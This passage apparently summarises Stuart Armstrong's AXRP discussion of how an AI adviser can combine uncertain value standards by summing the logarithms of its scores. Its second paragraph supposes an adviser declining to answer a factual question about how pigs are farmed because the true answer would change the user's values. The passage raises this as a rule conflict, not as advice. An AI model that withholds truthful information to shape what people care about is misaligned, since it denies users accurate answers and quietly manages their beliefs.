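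Armstrong advises being conservative in such situations and combining the candidates instead of choosing one. In AXRP, he suggests adding up the logarithms of an option's scores on each standard, which favours options that do fairly well on all of them. Suppose one option scores 10 on the first standard and 0.1 on the second, while another scores 3 on both. The first option has the higher total, but its logarithms add up to 0, while the second's add up to about 0.95. The adviser would therefore stick mostly to things that no rule strongly condemns.

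Armstrong warns that the method works badly when the standards are directly opposed. Suppose you ask the adviser how farms treat pigs, and it knows that a true answer will change what you care about. Under the first rule, it should not answer. But if you regard a refusal as a way of controlling what you think, it should answer under the rule of asking you. The adviser can't avoid the conflict by staying silent, because silence would break that rule.
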